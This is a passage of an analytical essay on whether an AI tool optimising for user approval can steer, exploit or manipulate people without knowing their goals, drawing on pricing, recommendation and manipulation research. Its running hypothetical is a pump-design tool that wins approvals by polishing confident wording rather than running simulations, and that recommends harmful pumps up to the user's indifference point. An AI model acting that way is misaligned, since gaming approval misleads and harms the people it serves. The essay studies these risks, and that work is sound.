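| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten drafts. Showing her the top-scoring draft of ten raises her acceptance rate from 50 to 82 per cent, and reaching 92 per cent takes another 90 drafts. (These are the rates at the top draft's average score. Her average acceptance rate is slightly lower, about 81 per cent for ten drafts, because a top draft that scores above that average raises the rate by less than one equally far below lowers it.) The tool raises her acceptance rate only by leaving out drafts that she would probably have rejected. It has not made the drafts as a group more persuasive or changed how she decides.

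The predictions don't have to be very accurate for this to work. If the tool's estimates correlate with the true scores at only 0.5, the draft it picks has on average half the advantage it would have with perfect estimates, which is 0.77 when picking from ten drafts and 1.25 when picking from a hundred. She accepts drafts with those scores 68 and 78 per cent of the time.

The features that the selected drafts share depend on what she responds to. Suppose each draft describes a different pump, and that wording and test results vary independently and continuously, with wording producing twice as large a spread in the scores as test results. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so wording accounts for four fifths of the variance and, on average, four fifths of the top draft's advantage. The best of ten drafts gains 1.54 points on average, about 1.23 from the wording and 0.31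 from the test result. Selection therefore brings her somewhat better pumps. If she responded mainly to test results, it would bring her much better ones, and a tool that counted acceptances would serve her well without any information about whether it did. But the search takes the tool the same effort whichever feature she responds to.

### What a seller needs to know

Economists faced a similar question when they began to advise governments. The Cowles Commission, a research group, wanted to estimate complete models of an economy and use them to choose policies. In 1953 Jacob Marschak argued that choosing a policy often requires much less than a complete model. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, explains that what a government needs to know depends on the decision. If it has tried a policy before and can adjust for changes in outside circumstances,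 forecasting the policy's effects is "just a table look-up exercise". If it has tried the same policy at other levels, it has to interpolate or extrapolate. It needs to know the underlying relationships only if nobody has tried the policy.

Marschak's example of an untried policy was a tax on a commodity. If buyers respond to the tax as they would to any other rise in price, then at a producer's price of 10 and a tax of 10 per cent they will buy as much as they used to buy at 11. A forecaster who knows the demand and supply curves can then work out the new market price, even though no such tax has ever existed. Heckman stresses that the forecaster needs both the curves and a link between the new policy and something that has varied in the past. A tax that changed at random in a market with no history of uncertainty might have no such link, and then past data could not be used to predict its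 effect.

The general lesson is what Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls Marschak's Maxim. To answer many policy questions, one needs only certain combinations of a model's parameters, and these are often much easier to identify than the parameters themselves. The weight of 2 on confident wording is a combination of this kind. We might write it as

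2 = e + b × r

where e is how much the engineer enjoys confident prose, b is how far confidence raises her estimate of reliability, and r is how much she values reliability. If confidence misleads her, e is 0 and b × r is 2. If she enjoys it, e is 2 and b × r is 0. To protect her, a helper would have to separate the terms, but the tool needs only their sum. To decide between polishing and testing it needs even less, since it is enough to know that the weight on wording is larger than the weight on a good result.

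A seller who sets a price is in the same position. The demand curve gives the quantity that customers will buy at each price, and together with the seller's costs it determines the most profitable price. Why they buy does not enter the calculation. Roth, Ullman and Wu (2015), in *Watch and Learn*, study a retailer who sets prices, observes what a buyer purchases, and never learns the function that describes how much she values the goods. In their simplest example there is one good, which costs the retailer 1 per unit. At price p the buyer purchases 1/(4p²) units, so

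profit = 1/(4p) − 1/(4p²)

This is highest at p = 2, where she buys 1/16 of a unit and the retailer earns 1/16.

In the example she buys this much because x units are worth √x to her. At a price of 2 she gets goods worth 1/4, pays 1/8 and is 1/8 better off. Suppose instead that advertising has led her to expect four times as much enjoyment as she gets, so that x units are worth only √x/4. As long as she keeps expecting √x, she buys the same amount at every price, so the retailer's best price is still 2. But the goods are now worth 1/16 to her and she still pays 1/8, so each purchase leaves her 1/16 worse off.

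Roth and colleagues prove that a retailer selling many goods can get close to the highest possible profit after a number of sales that grows only polynomially with the number of goods and the accuracy required. The proof assumes that the buyer's purchases follow, with limited errors, from a valuation with a suitably smooth and curved shape. These conditions concern only the valuation that explains her purchases, so they would hold equally if that valuation were mistaken about what the goods will do for her. A planner serving the public can use a similar method if it can measure the result directly. For example, a city can find tolls that minimise average travel time without knowing how congestion slows each road.

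Economists also use demand curves to judge welfare. In Heckman's account, the demand curve alone is enough to calculate how a price change affects consumers. But this calculation assumes that what people are willing to pay measures what they gain. For the misled buyer, it would show a benefit of 1/8 when she has actually lost 1/16. This assumption is normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the seller doesn't need it to set the price.

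### When ambiguity does get in the way

The argument began by assuming that the solver has the engineer's whole policy. Real solvers have only a record of some of her decisions. Explanations that fit this record may predict different decisions in other cases, so it matters which ambiguities are harmless.

Heckman's definition of identification for econometric models makes this precise. For each model m, let D(m) be what the data would show if m were true, and T(m) what the researcher wants to know. The data identify the answer if all models with the same D(m) also have the same T(m). Here the models are planner-reward pairs. If D is the engineer's whole policy, her reward function is not identified, but the summary she is most likely to accept is, because it can be worked out from the policy. If D covers only her decisions about two opening lines, her response to a pump for acid is not identified,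 and the solver can predict it no better than anyone else.

Ambiguity about a person's goals therefore hinders steering only when explanations that fit the data predict different responses to something the solver might offer, and the difference is large enough to change which offer is best. This often happens when further behaviour could distinguish between the explanations, but it cannot happen when no behaviour could, because the explanations then predict the same response to every offer.

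Research on inverse reinforcement learning makes much the same division. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates "representational" from "experimental" unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability, which Amin and Singh regard as superficial, arises because some changes to the rewards, such as doubling them all, don't change what a person should do. Experimental unidentifiability arises because an observer has seen the person in too few environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, the ambiguity between wants and mistakes. Rescaled rewards don't matter to a solver, and neither does whether the engineer is misled or pleased, if she behaves the same way in both cases. But a solver can lose approvals if it has seen her in only one environment, such as a plant that installs every pump she approves.

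The two hypotheses about confident wording show how the same question can involve both problems. Suppose the company adds a line to each page stating that software chose the wording. If the engineer had been treating confidence as evidence, she might well stop responding to it. If she simply enjoyed it, she would probably respond as before. The existing record isn't enough to predict which will happen, so the tool could lose approvals because her reasons are unknown. After a few weeks with the new line, the record would show how she responds, and uncertainty about her reasons would no longer affect the tool's forecasts for pages with that line. Her reasons might still be unclear. For example, if she did stop responding to confidence, it could be because she enjoys confident prose only when a person wrote it.

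Gaps of this sort can close quickly when the learner chooses what to observe. Amin and Singh prove that a learner that can watch a person in any environment it chooses can determine her rewards over d states to within an error of ε. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, so doubling the number of states adds only a fixed number of environments. In a simple maze, their method did significantly better than methods that learned from one environment. The guarantee assumes that the person acts optimally. The pump tool cannot move the engineer to another plant, but it chooses what to show her, which gives it some of the same power.

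Even for familiar offers, chance can mislead a solver that has only a small record. Heckman notes that many econometricians separate identification, which concerns what unlimited data would show, from inference, which concerns what a sample shows. Suppose the tool has made ten offers with confident wording and no good result, and ten with plain wording and a good result. If her true acceptance rates are 73 and 50 per cent respectively, the plain summaries will still do at least as well about one time in five by chance. With a hundred offers of each kind, this will happen less than one time in a thousand. Heckman adds that in applied work a small sample can itself create an identification problem. If the tool tracks 20 features of each summary and has only 15 decisions, many different sets of weights will fit all the decisions perfectly but may give different predictions for the next summary.

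Data is also scarce when people's responses change over time. Baumol (1965) warns in *The Empirical Determination of Demand Relationships* that a seller can observe only one point on a demand curve with any confidence, because the whole curve may have shifted before the second observation. An online shop can partly avoid this by showing different prices to different customers on the same day, which reveals how customers respond on average. The pump tool can't do the same because it has only one engineer. If her taste in summaries changes every month, the tool may never have enough recent decisions to predict her well. This would protect her from steering, which the ambiguity of her goals does not do.

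In most cases, though, the solver can collect the data it lacks. The tool gets another answer each time it submits a summary, and it can vary the wording to find out what works, as the algorithms that learn from offers do. The lasting gaps are in situations the tool cannot create, such as a first request for an acid pump.

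## How can a system learn to win acceptance from yes-or-no answers?

The pump tool can find out which summaries work only by trying some that don't, so it loses approvals while it learns. Researchers measure this loss as *regret*, which here means the difference between what a learner earns and what it would have earned if it had known from the start how people would respond. A seller who could have earned 124 by charging the best price throughout, but earned 120 while searching for that price, has a regret of 4. How regret grows with the number of offers matters most. If it grows in proportion, the seller still loses as much on the thousandth offer as on the first, but if it grows more slowly, the average loss per offer shrinks towards zero.

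When a chooser answers consistently, regret can grow so slowly that the learner needs only a handful of refusals over millions of offers. The learner discovers the part of her preferences that determines which offers she accepts, but not the reasons behind it. Differences between choosers slow the learning, and a chooser who refuses on purpose can prevent it.

### Finding a price

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied the simplest case in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). A seller with unlimited copies of something, such as a song, offers it to one buyer after another. Each buyer wants at most one copy and buys it if the price is no more than it is worth to her. The seller sees only whether she buys. In its *Test of Time 2003 Award*, the IEEE Computer Society credits the paper with founding the study of how sellers can learn from posted prices.

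Suppose prices run from 0 to 1 and every buyer values the song at 0.62, which the seller doesn't know. The seller searches in rounds, starting each one from the highest price anyone has accepted, or from 0 if no one has accepted a price yet. It raises the price in equal steps until a buyer refuses. It then squares the step size, which makes the steps much smaller, and begins the next round.

| Round | Step | Answers | Range left for the value |
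|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 accepted, 1 refused | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 refused | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.5625 accepted, 0.625 refused | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 1/256 | 14 prices up to 0.6172 accepted, 0.6211 refused | 0.6172 to 0.6211 |

After 20 offers, the seller has found the value to within 0.004. If it has 200 offers in total, it can stop searching and charge 0.6172 for the other 180. Its regret is then about 3.6 out of the 124 it could have earned, and about 2.5 of that regret comes from the four refusals.

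The steps are small because the two kinds of error have very different costs. A price slightly above 0.62 loses the whole sale, while a price slightly below it loses only the difference. A more obvious method would be to offer the midpoint of the remaining range every time. This narrows the range in fewer offers, but it can collect many more refusals. If the song is worth exactly 0.5 to every buyer and the seller has a million offers to make, the midpoint method gets 19 refusals and loses 9.5, while the cautious method gets 6 refusals and loses 3. (With a value of 0.62 and only 200 offers, the midpoint method happens to do better, with a regret of about 2.6. The advantage of caution lies in the worst case and the long run.)

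Each round of cautious search costs the seller little. When the step is 1/256, for example, the remaining range is 1/16 wide, so the seller makes at most 16 offers and loses at most 1/16 on each accepted offer. The total loss is at most 1, plus the cost of a single refusal. The number of rounds also grows very slowly with the number of offers, because each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Six rounds are enough for four billion offers. Robert Kleinberg and Leighton prove that regret grows in proportion to log log T, where T is the number of offers, and that no method can improve on this rate.

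### Buyers who differ

The cautious method treats every refusal as final. Suppose a buyer who values the song at 0.62 refuses a price of 0.5 by accident. The seller will never charge more than 0.5 again, and will lose at least 0.12 on every later offer, or about 120 over a thousand offers. The engineer who accepted confident summaries 73 per cent of the time would quickly mislead this method.

If answers vary, the seller has to estimate how often people accept each price, which takes far more offers. Suppose 60 per cent of buyers would accept a price of 0.5 and 52 per cent would accept 0.6. The lower price earns an average of 0.300 per offer and the higher one 0.312. The seller would need more than 4,000 offers at each price before the expected gap in average earnings was twice its standard error, but choosing the wrong price would lose only 0.012 per offer on average.

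Robert Kleinberg and Leighton also worked out how fast regret must grow when buyers differ. They measured regret against a seller that charges the best single price throughout. The figures below leave out constants and smaller factors, so they show only how the cases compare.

| Buyers' values | Growth of regret | At a million offers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | log log T | about 4 |
| Drawn at random from one well-behaved distribution | √T | 1,000 |
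| Any sequence at all | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

Even in the last case, a regret of 10,000 over a million offers is an average loss of only 0.01 per offer. Differences between buyers make learning slower and more expensive, but they don't prevent it. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (Babaioff, Dughmi and colleagues, 2011) covers a harder version of the random case, in which the seller has a fixed number of copies. An early sale at a low price may then use up a copy that a later buyer would have paid more for.

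*Online Learning in Online Auctions* (Blum, Kumar and colleagues, 2003) shows that methods from machine learning achieve similar results for sellers whether buyers name their own prices or only accept or reject the price on offer. This holds even though a bid shows how much a buyer is prepared to pay and an acceptance shows only that she will pay at least the offered price.

*Dynamic Pricing Without Knowing the Demand Function* considers a seller who learns how demand depends on price while selling. In one case the seller already knows the general form of that relationship, and in the other the seller knows much less about it. In the terms used for the pump tool, the seller is learning the acceptance function, averaged over customers, and the price is the output that varies.

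### Choosing what the buyer will buy

The retailer in *Watch and Learn*, by Roth and colleagues, has a harder problem, because it sells many goods and must find a good price for each. In the paper's example with one good, x units are worth √x to the buyer, the best price is 2, and she buys 1/16 of a unit.

The difficulty is that profit, plotted against price, can curve in ways that defeat the standard methods for finding a peak. Roth and colleagues get round this by treating profit as a function of the quantity the buyer purchases. In the example, selling x units at the highest price that still leads her to buy that much gives

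profit = √x/2 − x

This curve has a single smooth peak at x = 1/16. The retailer can't choose x directly, so it picks a target quantity and adjusts the price until the buyer purchases that quantity. It then uses the resulting profit to pick a better target.

Suppose the target purchase is 1/16 of a unit, or 0.0625, and the retailer changes the price each time by four times the gap between the purchase and the target. At a starting price of 1, the buyer purchases 0.25 units, which is too much, so the retailer raises the price to 1.75. She then buys about 0.082 units, and the price rises to 1.83, then 1.88 and 1.91, approaching 2. With many goods, the retailer adjusts each price according to the gap for that good.

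The final price does contain information about what she wants. At 1/16 of a unit, a little more of the good is worth 2 per unit to her, which is exactly the price. Roth and colleagues prove that for any bundle not on the edge of what she could buy, only one set of prices leads her to choose it, and each price equals the value she places on a little more of that good. The retailer therefore learns how much she will pay for slightly more at the bundles it has tried, but not whether the goods will live up to her expectations.

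The proof assumes that more of a good never makes the buyer worse off, that each extra unit adds noticeably less value than the one before, and that her valuation is smooth. It also assumes that multiplying all the quantities by the same number multiplies their total value by a fixed power of that number. In the example, four times the quantity is worth twice as much. Roth and colleagues call this condition more restrictive than the others, but several families of valuations common in economics satisfy it. The retailer's costs must also be well behaved.

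The method still works if the buyer makes small mistakes, as long as the retailer doesn't demand more precision than those mistakes allow. But it may need many purchases. In the general version, the guaranteed upper limit on the number of observations grows with the fourth power of the required accuracy and roughly the 9.5th power of the number of goods. Halving the permitted error multiplies this limit by 16, and doubling the number of goods multiplies it by more than 700. In a variant for buyers who make no mistakes, the limit depends far less on the required accuracy.

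The retailer's position is easier than the pump tool's because it sees how much of each good the buyer takes, which is more informative than a yes or a no, and because it deals with one buyer whose valuation stays the same. Roth and colleagues leave open what happens when a new customer arrives each time, because the average purchase of varied customers may not look like the choice of any sensible buyer, even if each customer chooses sensibly.

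### Recommendations that people will follow

Feng, Tang and Xu (2022), in *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users*, apply the cautious search to a problem much closer to the pump tool's. A platform such as TikTok can assess each video before showing it, while a user sees only whether the platform recommends it. The platform earns the same amount each time she watches a video. She knows how often it recommends videos of each quality, and follows its recommendations if they are worth following on average. The paper also mentions dating apps, which may want to give paying subscribers extra visibility even when those subscribers are not a user's best matches.

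Suppose the pump tool simulates every pump before proposing it, but shows the engineer only "recommended" or "not recommended". The tool proposes four kinds of pump.

| Kind of pump | Number in every 100 | Her gain from accepting one | Number to recommend for the most acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Good | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Middling | 40 | −2 | 30 |
| Poor | 30 | −5 | 0 |

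If the tool gave her no information, she would reject everything, because accepting all 100 pumps would leave her 170 units worse off. She follows recommendations if

λ₁δ₁π₁ + λ₂δ₂π₂ + λ₃δ₃π₃ + λ₄δ₄π₄ ≥ 0

where λ is the share of pumps of each kind, δ is her gain from accepting one, and π is the probability that the tool recommends it. The excellent and good pumps bring her 10 × 4 + 20 × 1 = 60 units. The tool can use up this gain by recommending middling pumps, which cost her 2 each, and 30 of them use it up exactly.

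In this example, the *threshold state* is middling. The tool gets the most acceptances by recommending every pump she likes better than a middling one, none she likes less, and just enough middling ones to leave her indifferent between following its advice and ignoring it. She then accepts 60 pumps in every 100, but on balance gains nothing compared with rejecting them all. If the tool recommended only pumps that were good for her, she would accept 30 and gain 60 units.

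The tool loses far more acceptances by recommending too many middling pumps than by recommending too few. If it recommended 28 instead of 30, it would lose 2 acceptances. If it recommended 31, following its advice would leave her worse off on average, so she would ignore it and the tool would lose all 60. Similarly, a seller whose price is slightly too high loses the whole sale.

Feng and colleagues first assume that the platform knows which kinds of video users like better than others, but not by how much. The platform then only has to find what share of videos to recommend, since it can always fill that share with the ones users like best. The pump tool starts by recommending half the pumps, which the engineer follows. It then tries 75 per cent, which she ignores, 56.25 per cent, which she follows, and 62.5 per cent, which she ignores. These are the same numbers as in the price search,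 without the offer at 1, and they are closing in on 60 per cent.

The tool can test a plan only when it recommends a pump. If it marks a pump "not recommended" and the engineer rejects it, her answer doesn't show whether she would have followed a recommendation. A plan that recommends only 1 pump in 100 takes about 100 pumps to test, so the algorithm starts by recommending a large share of pumps, halves that share until she follows a recommendation, and then makes finer adjustments. Feng and colleagues prove that with this approach, regret grows no faster than log log T. They also prove that no method can do better, even with more than two levels of recommendation, because any that did could be turned into a better way of setting prices.

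### What the platform learns about preferences

The search doesn't reveal how much the engineer likes each kind of pump. A second engineer might gain 8 from an excellent pump, lose 1 on a good one, lose 2 on a middling one and lose 50 on a poor one. Her gains and losses from the recommended pumps also cancel out: 10 × 8 − 20 × 1 − 30 × 2 = 0. She would respond to every plan in the search exactly as the first engineer does, so the tool would settle on the same 60 per cent. It could recommend "good" pumps to both women indefinitely without detecting that these pumps benefit the first engineer and harm the second.

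The tool does learn that both get the same total from the excellent and good pumps together, relative to what they lose from a middling one. This total determines how many middling pumps the tool can add. Feng and colleagues say more generally that their algorithm doesn't learn how strongly users like or dislike videos, or even whether users are better off watching a given kind, and that nobody could work these out from its results.

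They also show that not knowing what users believe poses the same mathematical problem for the platform as not knowing what they want. If users have their own beliefs about how common each kind of video is, those beliefs replace λ in the condition for following recommendations. Only the product of belief and preference then affects what users do, as with the engineer's judgement of cavitation risk.

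The difference can matter a lot to the person. Suppose a third engineer values excellent and good pumps as the first does, and is right about how common they are. She loses 4 units on a middling pump and believes 20 in 100 are middling. She loses 3 on a poor pump and believes 50 in 100 are poor. Multiplying each loss by the believed number of pumps gives 80 and 150, the same as for the first engineer, so she follows the same plans. But 40 in 100 pumps are actually middling, and the tool recommends 30 of them. She loses 120 units on those and gains 60 on the others, so following its advice leaves her 60 units worse off.

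Feng and colleagues suggest that the platform's payoff could include its users' welfare, but the platform would then need to know those users' utilities to work out which plans to try.

If the platform doesn't even know the order of users' preferences, it has more to learn. One version of the algorithm tries every relevant order and discards those that do badly. Its regret still grows as log log T, but the bound is multiplied by m × 2^(m − 1), where m is the number of kinds of video. That factor is 32 for the four kinds of pump and more than 10 million for 20 kinds. A different algorithm avoids this exponential factor, but its regret grows somewhat faster with the number of offers. The problem is much easier if preferences depend linearly on a single quantity, such as a pump's expected life. Only two orders are then possible, so regret grows at the original rate without the large factor.

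### People who don't fit the model

The users in this model are identical, consider only the current recommendation, and reason correctly from what the platform tells them. They also know how the platform makes its recommendations. Feng and colleagues suggest treating each round as a period long enough for users to learn this from experience. If that takes a month, a search that needs six rounds takes six months. Feng and colleagues leave psychological biases for later work.

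Differences between users can protect some of them. Suppose half the engineers are like the first one and the other half lose 4 on a middling pump instead of 2. The cautious half will follow recommendations only if the tool includes no more than 15 middling pumps in every 100. If the tool must use one plan for everyone, it can recommend 60 pumps and average 30 acceptances because only half the engineers follow, or recommend 45 and have all of them follow. It will recommend 45, which leaves the first engineer 30 units better off than if she rejected everything. This protection disappears if the tool can tell the two groups apart and give each its own plan. Feng and colleagues propose extending their method to use information about individual users in much this way.

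Whether buyers are short-sighted matters even more. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies buyers who care about their total gain over many sales. Its motivating example is online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy space repeatedly and has good reason to influence later prices.

Such a buyer can exploit the cautious price search. Suppose one buyer, who values the good at 0.62, receives all 200 offers. If she answers honestly, she gains about 1.1 in total, because the price soon rises almost to her value. Suppose instead that she refuses the first price of 0.5, and keeps refusing as the seller lowers it to 0.25, 0.0625 and about 0.004. The seller then concludes that the good is worth almost nothing to her and charges 0 for the remaining 196 offers. She gains about 121.5 in total, and the seller earns nothing.

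Amin and colleagues measure a seller's loss as *strategic regret*, the difference between what it would have earned from an honest buyer and what it actually earned. They show that no pricing method can stop this regret from growing in proportion to the number of offers if the buyer values later gains as much as immediate ones, but that a seller can learn successfully if she values later gains less. For example, if each offer mattered half as much to her as the one before, the four refusals would be worth about 0.08 to her, against 0.13 for answering honestly. A seller can also exploit her impatience by lowering its price slowly after a refusal, which makes her wait longer for a bargain.

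The engineer could use the same power over the pump tool. It polished summaries instead of running simulations because polishing won more approvals. If she rejected every summary that lacked a good test result, polishing alone would win no approvals, and a tool that counted acceptances would run the simulation. Until the tool's estimates changed, she would have to reject some pumps she would otherwise have gladly accepted. The tool would still be learning her acceptance function, but she would have chosen that function for its effect on the tool.

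Refusing offers you want in order to influence what the system learns works best when your answers make up most of the acceptance record. Someone who gives only one in a million of the answers loses the full benefit of any good offer she refuses and has almost no influence on what the system learns. In the market that Robert Kleinberg and Leighton describe, each buyer makes a single decision, so nobody gains by refusing a good price.

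## Can someone be exploited or manipulated by a system that does not know their goals?

In most of the examples so far, the people who dealt with a seller or a platform gained something or at least broke even. Exploitation means gaining from a regularity in someone's choices at that person's expense, and it requires no more knowledge of the person than those sellers and platforms had. Manipulation is harder to judge because philosophers disagree about what it is. Few of their definitions require a manipulator to know what the victim wants, but many require it to intend something, and a system that merely keeps whatever wording works may not intend anything.

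### Paying to go in a circle

The standard example of exploitation through predictable choices is the *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines someone who can have coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar (cups A, B and C). She can't taste a difference of one lump, so when two cups differ by one lump she prefers the one with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and because she has a sweet tooth she prefers three. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

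Suppose she holds A and will pay 1 unit of money to swap it for any cup she prefers. A trader makes her three offers.

| Offer | Why she accepts | Cup she now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A | It tastes sweeter | C | 1 |
| B for C | It tastes the same and has less sugar | B | 2 |
| A for B | It tastes the same and has less sugar | A | 3 |

She now has the cup she started with and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can begin again. The trader only needs to know that she will pay 1 unit to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. It doesn't need to know that the cups differ in sugar. She has no consistent ranking for the trader to discover, because a utility function that matched her choices would have to satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

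Whether she has lost anything still depends on what she cares about. If she enjoys swapping cups, and each swap is worth more than 1 to her, she has gained overall. The trader makes the same profit either way. Gustafsson considers a related defence of her choices, that a cup of A she paid for differs from a cup of A she could have kept for free. He replies that if we could draw such distinctions without limit, no sequence of choices would count as irrational.

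### People who notice

Most people would probably become suspicious when a trader offered to sell them back their original cup, but by then the coffee drinker has already paid 2 units and holds B, which she likes less than the A she started with. To avoid a loss, she has to anticipate the third offer.

If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last swap, from B to A, so accepting the second would leave her with A, 3 units poorer. She would rather keep C, so she refuses the second swap. She therefore makes only the first swap, pays 1 and gets the sweeter cup she wanted.

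Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but he describes another that works on someone who uses foresight. The trader first offers to let her keep A for a fee of 1, with no further offers. If she refuses, it will offer to exchange A for B at no charge, and if she refuses that, to exchange A for C. She knows she would accept the last offer, because she prefers C to A. She would therefore accept the second offer, because she prefers B to C. So her first choice is between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B. If she prefers A to B even with the fee, she pays it, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With more offers and suitably robust preferences, the same method could cost her over a million dollars.

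Gustafsson wants to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. He assumes that the victim knows the whole arrangement because, as he points out, losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. A commercial system does not have to disclose the arrangement, and it can hide the later offers or spread them over months. It can also learn when people become suspicious, because the acceptance function takes account of what they have seen before. If most people refuse the third swap, the record will include their refusals, and the trader can stop after two.

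People who notice they are being exploited can still limit their losses. In the models described earlier, users leave a platform when visiting does them more harm than good, and engineers ignore recommendations that would leave them worse off on average. How many real people have cyclic preferences that last long enough to cost them money is a separate, empirical question.

### What counts as manipulation

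Someone can lose money in this way without being lied to or pressured, so exploitation need not involve manipulation. Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) divides most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. For each account, we can ask whether a manipulator must have some idea of the victim's goals and whether it must intend anything.

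An influential account of the first kind, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, explains that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". A vulnerability can be a habit, such as taking confident wording as a sign of a reliable pump, so a manipulator can exploit it without knowing what the victim wants. But their definition also requires the influence to be intentional.

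Critics object that much manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is open about both the aim and the method. Still, research on AI commonly treats manipulation as hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper about warning users of manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. This definition depends on what the user knows about the system and does not require the system to know the user's goals. If the engineer's company printed a note on every page saying that software had chosen the wording to win her approval, the objective would no longer be hidden, though the wording might still mislead her.

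On trickery accounts, it is manipulation to lead someone into a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or a bad reason for acting. Claudia Mills, for example, describes a manipulator who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Such a manipulator needs some understanding of the reasons, but not of the victim's goals.

In pressure accounts, a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant but not impossible. For example, a doctor might let a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. This works only if the patient minds upsetting the doctor, so it depends more directly on what the victim wants. But a manipulator can still learn from experience which kinds of pressure work. A child can learn that crying in shops gets them sweets without understanding that it embarrasses their parents.

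Gregory Whitfield's definition of manipulation is unusual in requiring the manipulator to have a belief about the victim's goals. He says a manipulator intentionally tries to get someone to want or do something other than what the manipulator believes that person wants, and uses methods that hide the manipulator's intentions. If he is right, premise 2 of the comfortable argument is true of manipulation, though not of steering or exploitation.

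Other philosophers think manipulation requires much less. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how you do it, even if you are unaware of that aim. Michael Klenk holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their methods reveal good reasons to do what the manipulators want.

### Measuring manipulation in AI systems

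In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) try to make these ideas measurable. They examine four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't settle on one definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence a person if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. For the pump tool, one path in the diagram leads from the wording of a summary, through the engineer's belief about the pump, to the approval that the tool's developers reward. This path exists whether or not the tool represents her belief. But a system with an incentive may not act on it, since it may lack the data or ability to find the behaviour that would increase its reward.

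Carroll and colleagues use a notion of *intent* to identify systems that reliably act on such incentives. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind or moral status, and they admit that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Under one proposal they discuss, which co-author Henry Ashton adapted from criminal law, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

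Under Ashton's test, the pump tool intends to win the engineer's approval but not to mislead her, whereas a human manipulator would usually intend both. It intends to win her approval because it could have used plain wording, it observes whether she approves, it predicts that confident wording will make approval more likely, and approval raises its score. It doesn't intend to mislead her because it neither predicts nor observes what she believes about the pump.

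*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Covertness is hard to measure because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking them whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful indicator of manipulation that can sometimes mislead.

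The victim's goals matter most when judging *harm*. To decide whether the tool harmed the engineer, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judge which was better for her. That judgement requires an account of her interests, although the tool can harm her without one. Carroll and colleagues warn that the judgement will often be politically contentious, for example when a news feed changes someone's opinions.

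### A con artist, a cuckoo and the pump tool

A con artist tells homeowners that their roofs are about to collapse and sells them repairs they don't need. He knows the roofs are sound and hides his reason for lying, so he is a manipulator on most accounts. He even meets Whitfield's condition, because he can assume that nobody wants an unnecessary repair. But he needs to know very little else about his victims' goals. The same lie works on a homeowner who fears for her children and on one who fears for the value of the house.

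Biologists also use the word "manipulation" for animals that may understand nothing about their victims. In the late 1970s Richard Dawkins and John Krebs began to argue that, when animals' interests conflict, exaggerated signals can manipulate the receiver into acting against its own interests. They expected receivers to evolve greater resistance in response. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, write that "mind-reading" (predicting another animal's behaviour) is "not a necessary prerequisite" for manipulation to evolve, though it is probably a common one. They add that an animal is probably open to manipulation because its senses are tuned to predict the manipulator's behaviour.

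Many cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, where the chick may throw out the host's eggs or young. The hosts use begging calls to judge how much food to bring, and cuckoos take advantage of this. According to research cited in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood-Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, a single common cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to bring it as much food as they would bring a whole brood of their own chicks.

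Some cuckoo chicks even seem to learn which calls get them more food. Ten Cate (2021), in *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, describes an experiment with Horsfield's bronze cuckoo, whose chicks usually grow up in the nests of superb fairy-wrens and sound like young fairy-wrens when they hatch. When researchers moved newly hatched chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the chicks' calls first became more varied and then came to resemble those of young thornbills. The chicks could not have copied young thornbills, because none were in the nest. Ten Cate thinks the foster parents most likely brought more food after calls that sounded like their own young, and the chicks kept using those calls.

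The pump tool learned to write summaries in much the same way. If confident wording misleads the engineer, it does so because she takes it for a sign of a reliable pump, just as the parent birds take a call for a sign of hunger.

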